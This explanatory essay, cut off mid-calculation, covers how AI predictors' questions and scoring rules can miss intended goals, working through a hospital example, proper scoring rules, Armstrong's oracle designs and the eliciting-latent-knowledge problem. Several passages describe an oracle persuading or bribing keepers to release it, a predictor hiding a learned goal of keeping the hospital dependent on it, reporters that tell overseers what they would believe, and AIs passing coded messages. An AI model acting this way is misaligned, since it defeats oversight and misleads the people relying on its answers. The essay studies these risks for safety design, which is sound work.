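# Questions and objectives for advanced AI predictors: how they miss the intended goal, and how to specify them better

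## What a predictor is asked to do, and where the question can fail

A predictor is an AI system that outputs an answer or a probability about some fact or future event. A doctor might ask one how likely a patient is to survive the year, and a central bank might ask one what inflation will be in June. The system stops once it has answered, and the people who read the answer decide what to do with it. Before that, they chose which quantity to ask about and which score to train the system to increase. At each of these three choices, what is optimised can differ from what they want, even when the system predicts very well.

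The older name for such a system in the AI safety literature is an oracle. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) started from the concern that machine intelligence has no obvious limit at the human level, so a much more capable system with flawed goals could steer the future in a direction nobody wants. Giving such a system the right goals had proved harder than expected. An oracle seems to avoid part of the problem because it only answers questions and leaves the acting to humans. The paper examined various methods of controlling an oracle and found considerable difficulties even with this narrow design.

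One difficulty is that a predictor's answers can affect the world. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) illustrates this with a simple model in which an oracle picks one output from a list, and at least one of those outputs would eventually lead its keepers to release it, for example by persuading or bribing them. If release brings the highest possible reward, a reward-maximising oracle picks such an output whatever the question was. The assumption is deliberately pessimistic, since a design that is safe against an arbitrarily clever oracle should also be safe against a less capable one. The paper proposes two remedies. One is to reward the oracle only in episodes where nobody reads its answer (a counterfactual oracle). The other is to let it choose only from a short list of answers that people already believe to be harmless.

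Much of what goes wrong with predictors needs no such cunning, and it can happen with systems that people already use.

### Predictors in 2026

In 2012 the question-answering machine was hypothetical, but some AI systems now forecast public events about as well as the best human forecasters. Most use a large language model, often with tools for searching and calculating. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) covers any system in which a language model contributes to a scored prediction about something not yet observed.

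The forecasting website Metaculus runs contests in which AI forecasters can be compared with humans. An AI won its seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). A separate tournament sets bots against ten professional forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935, meaning that if the two sides were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 94% of the time. The bot team had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind the professionals, so AI forecasters vary widely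 in quality.

The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar verdict on its own benchmark, ForecastBench, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment, a company that sells their forecasts and so has an interest in the matter, objected in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the benchmark's questions are too easy to settle. It argued that anyone with a sports database can check whether Messi scored more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, whereas clients bring novel geopolitical scenarios and problems with little data. The company also complained that nobody had checked whether the top systems forecast independently or just aggregate market prices.

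The scores are still valid, but these objections limit what one can infer from them. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI equals or beats the top humans on traditional questions and asks how quickly that success declines on other kinds. His first example is a conditional question: if the Democrats win the next election, how does that change the chances of a stock market crash? People making decisions tend to want answers to such questions.

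### The parts of a question

The World Cup question is easy to write because the database directly counts what the question is about. Suppose instead that a hospital network treats 10,000 people a year for heart disease, and about 1,000 of them die within a year of treatment. Its managers want fewer patients to die, so they consult a predictor.

Xu and colleagues break a forecasting query into the target, the time horizon or the rule that resolves the event, and the required form of output. For a yes-or-no event Z, the predictor reports P(Z = 1 | I), the probability of the event given the information I available at forecast time. Someone who has to act on the answer must also consider what comes before and after that formula, so it helps to divide the question into five parts.

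| Part | What it fixes | The hospital network's first attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variable | The quantity the answer is about | Whether a patient dies within 365 days of treatment |
| Resolution procedure | The rule or measurement that decides afterwards which answer was correct | The network's own death records |
| Conditions | What the answer takes for granted | Care as it is now, or some proposed care plan |
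| Score | How many points an answer earns once the outcome is in | The Brier score, explained below |
| Use | What people do with the answer | Give high-risk patients more nursing; choose one care plan for everyone |

The resolution procedure is easy to leave vague, because people feel they know what "dies within a year" means. Carrying it out can also be expensive. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking an oracle whether a medical treatment will work yields useful information only if someone tries the treatment in the cases that determine the reward. In their harder example, the question is which of several research projects is most likely to succeed. Funding only the project that the oracle recommends leaves nothing to compare it with. They suggest also funding a second project, chosen at random, and rewarding the oracle by how much better its own choice did. This gives a usable score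 but requires funding a project that the oracle didn't recommend.

The conditions of a forecast include a date. If a predictor has already seen last year's deaths, its score for forecasting them does not measure foresight. Xu and colleagues describe two ways this happens: the evidence supplied with the question can contain information from after that date, or the language model's training text can already include the outcome.

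The use of a forecast is separate from the forecast itself, so a predictor can do well on everything else in the table and the decision can still turn out badly. The survey cites the M6 forecasting competition as an example of the difference between predictive skill and profitable decisions.

### Goal, proxy and objective

The intended goal is what the person asking wants to know or bring about, which for the hospital managers is fewer deaths. Training needs a measurable quantity to stand in for that goal. This quantity is called the proxy, and the network's count of recorded deaths is an example. The objective is the quantity that training or selection pushes the predictor to increase, such as the average score its answers get when someone checks them against those records.

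*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example of a proxy. A machine learning system recommends how many calories a person should eat to improve their fitness. The best intake depends on physical activity, which the system cannot measure, so it uses the step count from a fitness tracker. Someone who swims for an hour every morning would log hardly any steps and might get advice meant for someone who sits all day. Everitt and colleagues then add an estimate of walking distance that depends only on the step count, and show that it is of no use to a system that already has the step count. The hospital network could make the same mistake at greater expense by building ten dashboards that all draw on one incomplete set of death records, since the dashboards would hold no more information about the patients than the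 records do.

### Scores that make honesty pay

Suppose a patient's true chance of surviving the year is 0.7, and count survival as 1 and death as 0. The Brier score is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A predictor that reports 0.7 scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the patient lives and 0.7² = 0.49 if the patient dies, so its expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A predictor that reports 0.9 scores 0.01 if the patient lives and 0.81 if the patient dies, so its expected score is worse, at 0.25.

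The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome. It is never above zero, and higher is better. The honest report has an expected score of 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 = −0.611, and the exaggerated one has 0.7 × ln 0.9 + 0.3 × ln 0.1 = −0.765. The last column of the table shows a third candidate, the absolute difference between report and outcome, without squaring.

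| Reported chance of survival | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) | Expected absolute error (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.21 | −0.611 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 (exaggerated) | 0.25 | −0.765 | 0.34 |

Exaggeration loses under the Brier and log scores and wins under absolute error, where the best report of all is a flat 1, with an expected error of 0.30. For the Brier score one line of algebra covers every case. If the true probability is p and the report is r, the expected score is

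p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The report enters only through (r − p)², which is smallest when r equals p.

A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports its true probability, provided the report does not affect the outcome. (For the Brier score, flip the sign so that higher is better.) Armstrong and O'Rourke give a recipe for making such rules, which also works for quantities other than probabilities. Take any strictly convex, differentiable function g, and when the predictor reports o and the true value turns out to be F, pay it

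S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) g′(o).

The expected score is the height, at E(F), of the line tangent to the curve g at o. A convex curve lies above its tangent lines, so that height is greatest when the line touches the curve at E(F), which happens when the predictor reports the expected value. Choosing g(o) = o² gives S = F² − (F − o)², which is F² minus the Brier score. The F² term doesn't change which report is best as long as the report doesn't influence F. If the report can influence F, the predictor may score higher by changing F than by predicting it accurately, and the proof no longer holds.

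In practice, the "true probability" is the predictor's own best estimate from the evidence it has. A proper scoring rule gives the predictor its best expected score when it reports that estimate, but the rule does not correct a poor estimate.

A predictor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the patients it gives a 30% chance of dying do die. Calibration is a reasonable requirement, but it is not enough. A predictor that gives each of the network's 10,000 patients a 10% chance of dying is perfectly calibrated if 1,000 of them die, but it doesn't help the nurses decide whom to visit. Suppose a second predictor gives 2,000 patients a 30% chance and the other 8,000 a 5% chance, and that 600 and 400 of them die, respectively. It is just as well calibrated and far more useful, and it has a better Brier score, at 0.08 against 0.09 (lower is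 better). Statisticians call the second predictor sharper. Xu and colleagues take the aim of forecasting to be the sharpest predictions that remain calibrated, and they note that forecasters built on language models often have trouble with calibration.

### Four ways the hospital network can go wrong

The network may ask about the wrong variable. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 deaths happen in its own hospitals, and its records miss the 400 that happen at home or elsewhere. The managers ask which discharge policy will lead to the fewest recorded deaths. The predictor answers that sending very ill patients home sooner will cut recorded deaths from 600 to 450. The total stays at 1,000. A more accurate predictor would not help, because this answer is already correct.

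A score can also reward something other than the best answer. If the network trains its predictor on absolute error, then for any patient whose risk of dying is below one half, reporting zero gives the lowest expected error. For a patient whose risk is 0.3, the honest report has an average error of 0.42, while a report of zero has an average error of 0.30. Most of the network's patients are below one half, so training pushes the predictor towards listing nearly everyone as certain to live, including the patients the nurses most need to find.

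An answer can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose the predictor gives a patient a 0.30 chance of dying, a nurse starts phoning her every day, and her risk drops to 0.15. The managers were hoping for this, but the forecast now looks too high, and a training process that learns from the case will push the next such forecast down. A forecast can also be self-fulfilling, as when a high predicted risk leads a doctor to hold back a demanding treatment and the patient dies for lack of it. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a matter of incentives, since a question-answering system may gain from influencing the world with its answer instead of passively predicting what will happen.

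The last failure comes from searching through many predictions for the best one. Suppose the managers can choose from 50 care plans, all of which would leave mortality at 10%. The predictor is right on average about each plan, but each forecast has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The managers adopt the plan with the lowest predicted mortality. Because the plans are equally good, this is simply the plan whose forecast has the largest downward error, typically about 2.25 points. The managers therefore expect roughly 225 fewer deaths a year, but mortality stays at 10%.

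### Bad objectives and wrongly learned goals

None of these failures requires the predictor to have plans of its own. Any of them could happen with a simple statistical model that has no goals, or with a very capable AI that only maximises the score the network set for it.

AI safety researchers also worry that a system trained on a good objective will learn some other goal that happened to go along with it during training. They usually call this inner misalignment or goal misgeneralisation, and they call the choice of a bad objective outer misalignment or misspecification. Suppose the network trains its predictor with a proper scoring rule against a complete national register of deaths. A sufficiently capable system might still learn the goal of keeping the hospital dependent on it. During training, accurate answers serve that goal, so the system's scores look the same as an honest predictor's.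 The difference appears only later, when a less accurate answer would serve the goal better.

Rewriting the question or replacing the score can fix a badly chosen objective, but neither will reliably change a goal the system has already learned. The subject here is the badly chosen objective, including how people use the answers.

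## Writing the question: the measured quantity and the one that matters

Training a predictor on past outcomes requires someone to decide what those outcomes were. For the hospital network, that decision is an entry in its death records. In a forecasting contest, it is the organisers' ruling. The score compares the predictor's report only with that decision, so the best-scoring report is the probability that the event will be recorded as having happened, which can be quite different from the probability that it happens.

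Take a patient whose true chance of dying within the year is p. Let c be the chance that the records show the death if it happens, and f the chance that they show a death if the patient is alive. The chance of a recorded death is then

q = cp + f(1 − p).

The expected Brier score of a report r is (r − q)² + q(1 − q), by the same algebra as before, so the best report is q. If the true risk p is 0.30, and the records include 60% of deaths and no false ones, q is 0.18. Reporting 0.18 has an expected score of 0.148, while reporting the true risk has a worse one, 0.162, so training pushes the predictor towards reporting 0.18.

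If the records caught the same share of everyone's deaths, the managers could divide each answer by 0.6 and carry on. They probably don't. Suppose two patients both have a true risk of 0.30. One lives across the road from the hospital and would almost certainly die there, so c is 0.9. The other lives alone two hours away, and c is 0.2. The best-scoring reports are 0.27 and 0.06, and a nurse with time for one visit crosses the road. A more capable predictor makes this worse, because it learns more exactly whose deaths go unrecorded. (A general-purpose language model that has never trained on the network's records may still answer the question in its everyday sense. The pressure comes from the training.)

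Human forecasters also have an incentive to predict how a question will be resolved rather than the event itself. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2013, with more than 200 questions about topics such as oil prices and clashes in the East China Sea. The contest used Brier scores, so someone had to code each outcome as 1 or 0, even when it was ambiguous. On the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, an experienced player complained that a badly defined question forced people to "forecast the organizers of this game instead of the apparent question".

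Forecasters lose points when they answer a different question from the one asked. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, recalls a question on whether French or Swiss investigators would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some forecasters with strong views read it as asking whether Israel had killed him, and answered no. The best forecasters listed the ways polonium could have got there, of which an Israeli assassination was only one, and gave higher probabilities. The investigators did find polonium. The scoring was fair, but anyone who wanted to know whether Arafat had been killed, and by whom, learned very little from a correct "yes".

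### How recorded deaths fall

Besides sending very ill patients home, the hospital network can lower its count by transferring them to other hospitals or losing touch with them. Suppose it stops sending reminders about check-ups, so more patients lose touch and die without the network recording their deaths. Suppose also that it could pay nurses to phone patients at home, which would save 50 lives and reveal half of the home deaths that its records now miss.

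| Plan | Recorded deaths | Unrecorded deaths | All deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transfer the sickest patients elsewhere | 450 | 570 | 1,020 |
| Stop sending reminders | 540 | 470 | 1,010 |
| Carry on as now | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Phone patients at home | 760 | 190 | 950 |

The two columns rank the plans in opposite orders. The phone calls are the only plan that saves anyone, but they look disastrous in the first column because they improve the records as well as the care. Even a perfect forecast of that column would lead the managers to choose the transfers.

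### Disputed rulings

Betting markets can have a similar problem. In 2025 users of Polymarket, a website for betting on future events, bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. On June 24 he appeared in an outfit that many people called a suit. But the rules depended on what credible news outlets reported. DL News quotes a message in which one participant told other users that what counted was whether the media believed it was a suit, not whether users did. He thought the media plainly did. Polymarket stated on July 1 that "a consensus of credible reporting" had not confirmed it, according to Protos' *Polymarket's $58M Zelenskyy suit bet will be decided today*.

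Holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on disputes on Polymarket. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that the question of whether Zelensky had worn a suit first settled as "yes" and then, after a challenge and a vote, as "no". The token holders had set a precedent for "no" in May, when they decided that a similar outfit was not a suit. Shortly before the final review, "yes" shares were trading at 2% of their full value, according to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed $200M Zelensky 'suit' market*. That price was a good forecast of the vote, but it would be odd to read it as the probability that the jacket and trousers were a suit.

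Reasonable people could disagree about the suit. The outcome of an earlier Polymarket question, on whether Ukraine would agree to Donald Trump's proposed mineral deal, is harder to defend. The question settled as "yes" although the two sides had reached no agreement, and when users challenged the result, a large holder of UMA tokens cast many votes to keep it. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* adds that Polymarket acknowledged the ruling went against its users' expectations.

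CryptoSlate also mentions a baseball game that Polymarket's process awarded to the Dodgers even though the Astros won 18–1. If errors like this are rare and random, they matter least, because they add only a little to f and make the scores slightly noisier. The mineral deal is more worrying because someone with many votes could change the ruling, and a predictor trained on many such cases would score better by learning how large token holders vote.

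### The burning building

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, gave an early statement of the general problem. He imagines an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you are in a wheelchair. The device doesn't understand English, so you point it at a photograph of her and ask it to maximise her distance from the centre of the building. The request is met when the gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

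You might then add a condition that the building must not explode, but then she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. You could rule that out too, but you would also want her unburned and not too traumatised, and you would probably accept the death of the family dog but not of a neighbour. Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." The wish sounds safe to the person making it because people never seriously consider plans they would find appalling.

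The device also has an Emergency Regret Button, and it steers away from any outcome in which the user presses it. However, a flaming beam kills the user before he can reach the button. The button was a second measurement, meant to catch whatever the first one missed, but it stays unpressed whether the user is satisfied or dead.

How badly a wish turns out depends on how strongly the device optimizes for it. Firefighters rescue people from buildings far more often than gas main explosions throw them out, so a device that only slightly raised the odds of someone ending up "further from the building" would mostly produce ordinary rescues. Bizarre outcomes predominate when the device selects for extreme distances.

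In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky explained that the story is about how much information a goal must contain before a system pursuing it does what people want. It is often misread as a claim that an advanced AI would fail to understand or predict what people value. A good predictor might know that the hospital managers care about deaths at home, and might tell them so if they asked. But when they ask about recorded deaths, a score computed from the network's records gives it no points for acting on that knowledge.

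### Why a partial measure helps at first

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out the conditions under which even a more sensible proxy than distance from a building is not good enough.

In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world. The person's utility U is continuous and increases with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and increases with every attribute. Once the resources run out, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute i has a minimum value, bᵢ. The person gives a machine a proxy that increases with J < L of the attributes and does not depend on the rest. The machine then changes the world gradually until the proxy reaches its maximum. They assume nothing else about how the machine works.

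If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the machine could lower it further and use the freed resources to increase the proxy.

That need not be a disaster, since some floors are high enough to be acceptable. The main theorem shows that it is a disaster if, for every level of utility u, the set of feasible states with utility at least u is compact (closed and bounded). Under this condition, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Optimising the proxy then ends at or below any given u, however low, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, so the condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

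The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy among all states with utility of at least u. Taking a little from an omitted attribute and using it to raise the proxy gives a new feasible state. Its proxy is higher than that of any state with utility of at least u, so its own utility must be below u. A machine that keeps raising the proxy must therefore end up in a state with utility below u.

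This can happen with only two attributes. Suppose the hospital network has 100 nurses, with w on the wards and h making home visits, and the value to patients is ln w + ln h. Doubling the number of nurses in either group adds the same value, so an extra nurse adds more value where there are fewer nurses. Recorded deaths depend only on the number of ward nurses. The managers start with 20 nurses on the wards and keep moving more there from home visits.

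| Ward nurses (the proxy) | Home nurses | Value to patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 80 | 7.38 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 80 | 20 | 7.38 |
| 95 | 5 | 6.16 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 2.30 |

Following the proxy works very well for the first 30 nurses. A trial that stopped at 50 would show recorded deaths falling and patients better off, and the managers might well conclude that their measure works. By 80 the gains are gone, and beyond that the value falls without limit as home care approaches zero. With a floor, such as a law requiring at least 15 home nurses, the worst outcome would be 7.15, a modest loss.

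Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but give the system only two of these to optimise. Whichever two they chose, total utility rose for a while and then fell below its starting level. Economists have long studied the human version, the principal–agent problem, in which an employer rewards what it can observe and gets less of what it can't. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also compares the AI problem to this one.

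If the managers ask a predictor every month which reassignment of nurses would cut recorded deaths most, and then make that reassignment, they and the predictor together behave like the machine in the model, even though the predictor itself only makes forecasts. Asking once takes them only one step, but that step can be large if they search through many plans for the one with the best forecast.

### What it takes to stop in time

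The paper offers two remedies. One is to forbid the machine to change any attribute that the proxy leaves out. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain, as long as the proxy values the attributes it includes the way the person does. For the hospital, this means keeping 80 nurses on home visits. All the nurses already have work, so the wards stay at 20 and nothing improves. The rule is safe, but when the proxy contains a single attribute, the machine can improve it only by using idle resources. With two or more attributes in the proxy, the machine can also gain by shifting resources between them. The rule also requires someone to protect a long list of attributes, including ones nobody has thought of, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that this is hard.

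The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. An attribute's sensitivity is the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. With 20 nurses on the wards and 80 on home visits, the sensitivities are 1/20 and 1/80, so ward care is the right thing to measure for now. With 50 nurses on each, the sensitivities are equal, and the managers should stop moving nurses. This method rests on a theorem that a proxy built from the most sensitive attributes guarantees improvement for small enough changes.

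This remedy depends on several assumptions. The machine must not waste resources, for example by badly damaging home care for a tiny gain on the wards. Without that assumption, the best guaranteed policy is to switch the machine off immediately, for a gain of zero. Changes must also be slow compared with how often people check. The most awkward requirement is that the people checking must know the current sensitivity of every attribute, including those they left out of the proxy because they were hard to measure. In theory, combining the two remedies does better still. If the proxy at each step contains the most and least sensitive attributes and everything else stays fixed, the process converges on the best possible state, given a concave U and a convex C.

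### A contest for good questions

In *Contest* (2019), Stuart Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle. He asked for questions suited to the two designs in his earlier paper *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*: the counterfactual oracle, rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, and the low-bandwidth oracle, which chooses from a short list. He soon added more rules. Entrants had to fix the length of each episode and explain how to calculate the outcome. The oracle had to receive its reward by the end of the episode and could normally run only once.

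A surprising number of entries failed on these points. One was to ask a low-bandwidth oracle to pick the most likely solution to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien life, from a list of possible answers. The entry included no way to find out by the end of the episode which answer was right. Another was to ask "What is good?", and a participant pointed out that scoring the reply would require a definition of good. A third was to have the oracle list the best questions to ask it. Armstrong replied that if nobody sees a counterfactual oracle's list, there is no obvious way to reward the oracle. These questions are interesting, and some concern facts that people cannot check at all, but none came with a resolution procedure.

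The winning entries relied on ordinary human work. Armstrong's *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (June 2020) reports that Wei Dai won the $350 prize for the counterfactual oracle. One of Dai's entries asked the oracle to predict the best future posts on an AI safety forum. If nobody read the prediction, the forum would carry on as usual, and software would compare the predicted posts with those readers rated highest.

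Dai and a user called William_S shared the $350 prize for the low-bandwidth oracle. William_S proposed listing possible criticisms of a plan for building safe AI. The oracle picks one and another is picked at random. People then spend some time thinking about both, and the oracle gets its reward if they find its choice more useful. In Dai's entry, the oracle is asked where to look for evidence of the most serious crime in progress, and its reward depends on what a search finds.

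Even in the winning questions, what people measure differs from what they want. Forum readers can overrate a post, a criticism can seem useful only because it is clever, and planted evidence counts as much as real evidence unless the investigators notice it was planted.

The remaining $300 went to ideas that Armstrong found innovative but not quite workable. Half of it went to cousin_it for what Armstrong called the "bucket chain" flaw. Suppose an oracle predicts the message that people would write a week from now, and those people are reading a prediction from the week after. A hostile AI that appears months later could then pass a message back to the present one week at a time. Questions that look harmless individually can form this chain if they are asked in overlapping periods, so the rules for a question may need to specify when nobody may ask another one.

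### Drafting a question

Here is a procedure that would have caught most of these mistakes, applied to the hospital network.

1. Write down the intended property without mentioning any data. The managers might write "how many of our heart patients die within 365 days of treatment, wherever they are". This costs a meeting, possibly a bad-tempered one, since some of the doctors will say that they care about years of good health and not just survival.

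2. Name the measurement, including the source, the date on which someone will read it, and who settles disputes. Precision means giving up cases that people care about. A question that sai_39 asked on Good Judgment Open about US strikes on Venezuela counted only strikes by the US military that someone publicly acknowledged, and excluded CIA operations. The wording makes a ruling much easier, but after a secret CIA attack the correct answer would still be "no".

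3. List the states of the world in which the property and the measurement differ, in both directions. For the hospital these include deaths at home, transfers, lost patients and clerical errors. The cost is the time of people who know how the records work, and they will never finish, for the reasons Yudkowsky gives. A rough estimate of how often each case occurs tells them which ones deserve attention.

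4. Ask who or what can influence the measurement. The managers control transfers, doctors write the death certificates, and the predictor's own answer may change how staff treat a patient. Protecting the measurement usually means giving it to outsiders, who charge for their work and know less about the patients.

5. Add a second measurement, or narrow the question. A second measurement helps only if it fails in different places from the first.

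A cheap second measurement for the hospital would be to trace a random 500 of the 9,400 patients who have no recorded death. If 400 of the 9,400 have died, the sample would contain about 21 of them, which scales up to an estimate of about 400 unrecorded deaths, with a standard error of about 85. That is enough to show that the records are missing hundreds of deaths, but far too rough to tell a plan with 1,000 deaths from one with 1,020. The network would need to trace nearly everyone, or pay for access to a national death register, to detect that difference.

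Narrowing the question takes less work. Good Judgment Open's *Will there be a lethal confrontation* (2015) defined a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea as one with at least three deaths. This spares the organisers an argument over a single death, but a clash that killed two sailors would not count. The hospital could likewise ask only about deaths on its own wards among patients it never transfers. It could answer that question well from its records, but its managers would have to remember not to use the answer to choose a discharge policy.

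With the register, the question might become: "Of the patients we treat for heart disease in 2027, how many will the national death register list on 31 March 2029 as having died within 365 days of treatment?" The extra three months allow for late entries. The network now has to wait until 2029 to score the answer, and the count will still miss anyone who dies abroad.

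## Asking about facts that people cannot check

The hospital network can pay for access to a death register, but no register records whether a patient who died alone at home was in pain. Nobody can write a resolution procedure for that question at any price. A predictor might still represent the answer in its internal calculations, because pain affects things that people do record, such as how many tablets were left in the packet. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a system to report such facts honestly. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, explains the problem using an imaginary burglary.

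### The vault and the diamond

A building called the SmartVault protects a diamond. It is full of sensors and machinery, and its owners can watch the room through a camera. They don't know how to work the machinery well enough to stop a clever thief, so they build an AI system to operate the machinery for them, in three steps.

1. A predictor takes what the camera has shown so far and a proposed sequence of actions. It outputs the video that the camera would record next if the vault carried out those actions.
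2. People watch predicted videos and say whether the outcome looks good. A second model learns to imitate their verdicts.
3. A planner searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video gets the best verdict.

The diamond can disappear even if every part works as designed. If a sequence of actions puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, its predicted video looks as good as a video of a foiled robbery. The actions are too complicated for the owners to spot the trick by reading them. The owners could install more cameras that watch one another, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on this, because a capable enough planner might find a way around any set of sensors. They also think it is dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect against one's own AI.

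The predictor correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond after a thief has covered the lens with a picture, so its calculations must somehow reflect the picture. The owners therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter answered "no" whenever those calculations implied a theft, the owners could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

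### Two reporters with the same score

The owners can train the reporter only on questions they can answer themselves. They might let a weak AI run the vault with plans so simple that anyone can see what happened, label those cases, and hope that the reporter still answers accurately when the plans get more complicated.

To see what else the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayesian network, a set of variables joined by arrows that show which depend on which. The predictor's network might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person's has a single variable for where the diamond is. One possible reporter, the direct translator, converts the predictor's variables into the person's. It goes through the points in space, finds the diamond in the robber's bag, and answers "no". Another, the human simulator,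 uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe. The video looks fine, so it answers "yes".

Suppose the owners label 1,000 simple cases and get every one right. The direct translator and the human simulator both match all 1,000 labels, so training favors neither. If the owners were fooled in ten cases, the direct translator matches 990 labels and the human simulator still matches 1,000. More careful labelling can narrow this gap but cannot make the translator score higher. Now suppose the planner finds 100 plans that remove the diamond without any visible sign. The human simulator reports none of these removals, while the direct translator reports all 100, provided the predictor has represented them correctly.

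When two reporters score equally, the choice between them depends on other tendencies of the training method, such as a preference for simple solutions. That preference favours the simulator once the predictor is large enough, because the simulator is then the simpler of the two. It needs a whole model of human reasoning, but that model has a fixed size. To look up an answer, the translator needs a kind of dictionary from the predictor's variables to human ones, which grows as the predictor becomes larger and less like a person. For example, counting the people in a room is easy if the predictor has a variable for each person, and much harder if it tracks only atoms.

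Christiano and colleagues don't claim that this will happen in any particular system. They use a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for a plausible case where it fails. One such case is enough to reject the method. They chose this standard because a method that works on today's systems might stop working on more capable ones with little warning.

### Proposals and their counterexamples

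One proposal is to get better labels by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the case, since the operator knows what happened. Suppose the camera software has 100 flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates this observer gets the label wrong. The proposal can still fail if the reporter imitates a much more patient observer who checks all 100 flaws. That reporter matches every label that the direct translator matches, but it would miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

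Another approach is to judge a reporter by how it gets its answers, penalising it according to how much of the predictor's computation it uses. A human simulator needs the finished video, which the predictor computes last, whereas a direct translator could stop as soon as the predictor had computed where the diamond was. But suppose a robber rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the robber will take it. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either "the diamond is safe" or "people will think so" therefore finishes sooner than an honest one, and it answers "safe" even if the robber then takes the diamond.

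The Alignment Research Center then held a contest for further ideas, which drew 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to *ELK prize results*. The most common winning idea was to reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Accurate answers about the vault should be very useful for that. But inaccurate answers can be useful too, because the reporter could send the second AI a message in code by choosing "yes" or "no" on questions that people can't settle.

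Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that training penalise a reporter whose answer changes suddenly while the predictor's internal state barely changes. Suppose a robber raises a screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second on the next attempt, then in a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical, but a human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". The proposal fails if the predictor represents the world as something like a list of sentences. Adding the word "not" would then barely change the internal state but completely change the world it describes, so the direct translator's answer would change suddenly and be penalised.

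### When correct feedback makes honesty pay

These counterexamples are stories about particular methods, but *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about a whole class of methods. The paper uses causal influence diagrams, graphs in which circles stand for facts about the world, squares for an AI system's decisions, and diamonds for its reward. An arrow into a square shows what the system can observe before it decides. If the developers can't observe a fact, no arrow can run directly from that fact to the reward.

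Suppose a question asks for the value of Y, such as whether a piece of code is correct, and the system answers D. The answer is truthful if D equals Y. It is honest if D is the most probable value of Y according to the system's model of the world, given what the system has observed. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If the referee repeats a linesman's mistake, the call is honest but not truthful.

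Developers can't see a system's beliefs, so they can't reward honesty directly. Rewarding truth works surprisingly well as a substitute. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a system that gives the code an 80% chance of being correct expects 0.8 from answering "correct" and 0.2 from answering "incorrect". The honest answer pays best even if that 80% is badly mistaken. Random errors by the evaluator don't change this. If the evaluator gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, regardless of the code, "correct" matches the verdict with probability

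0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74,

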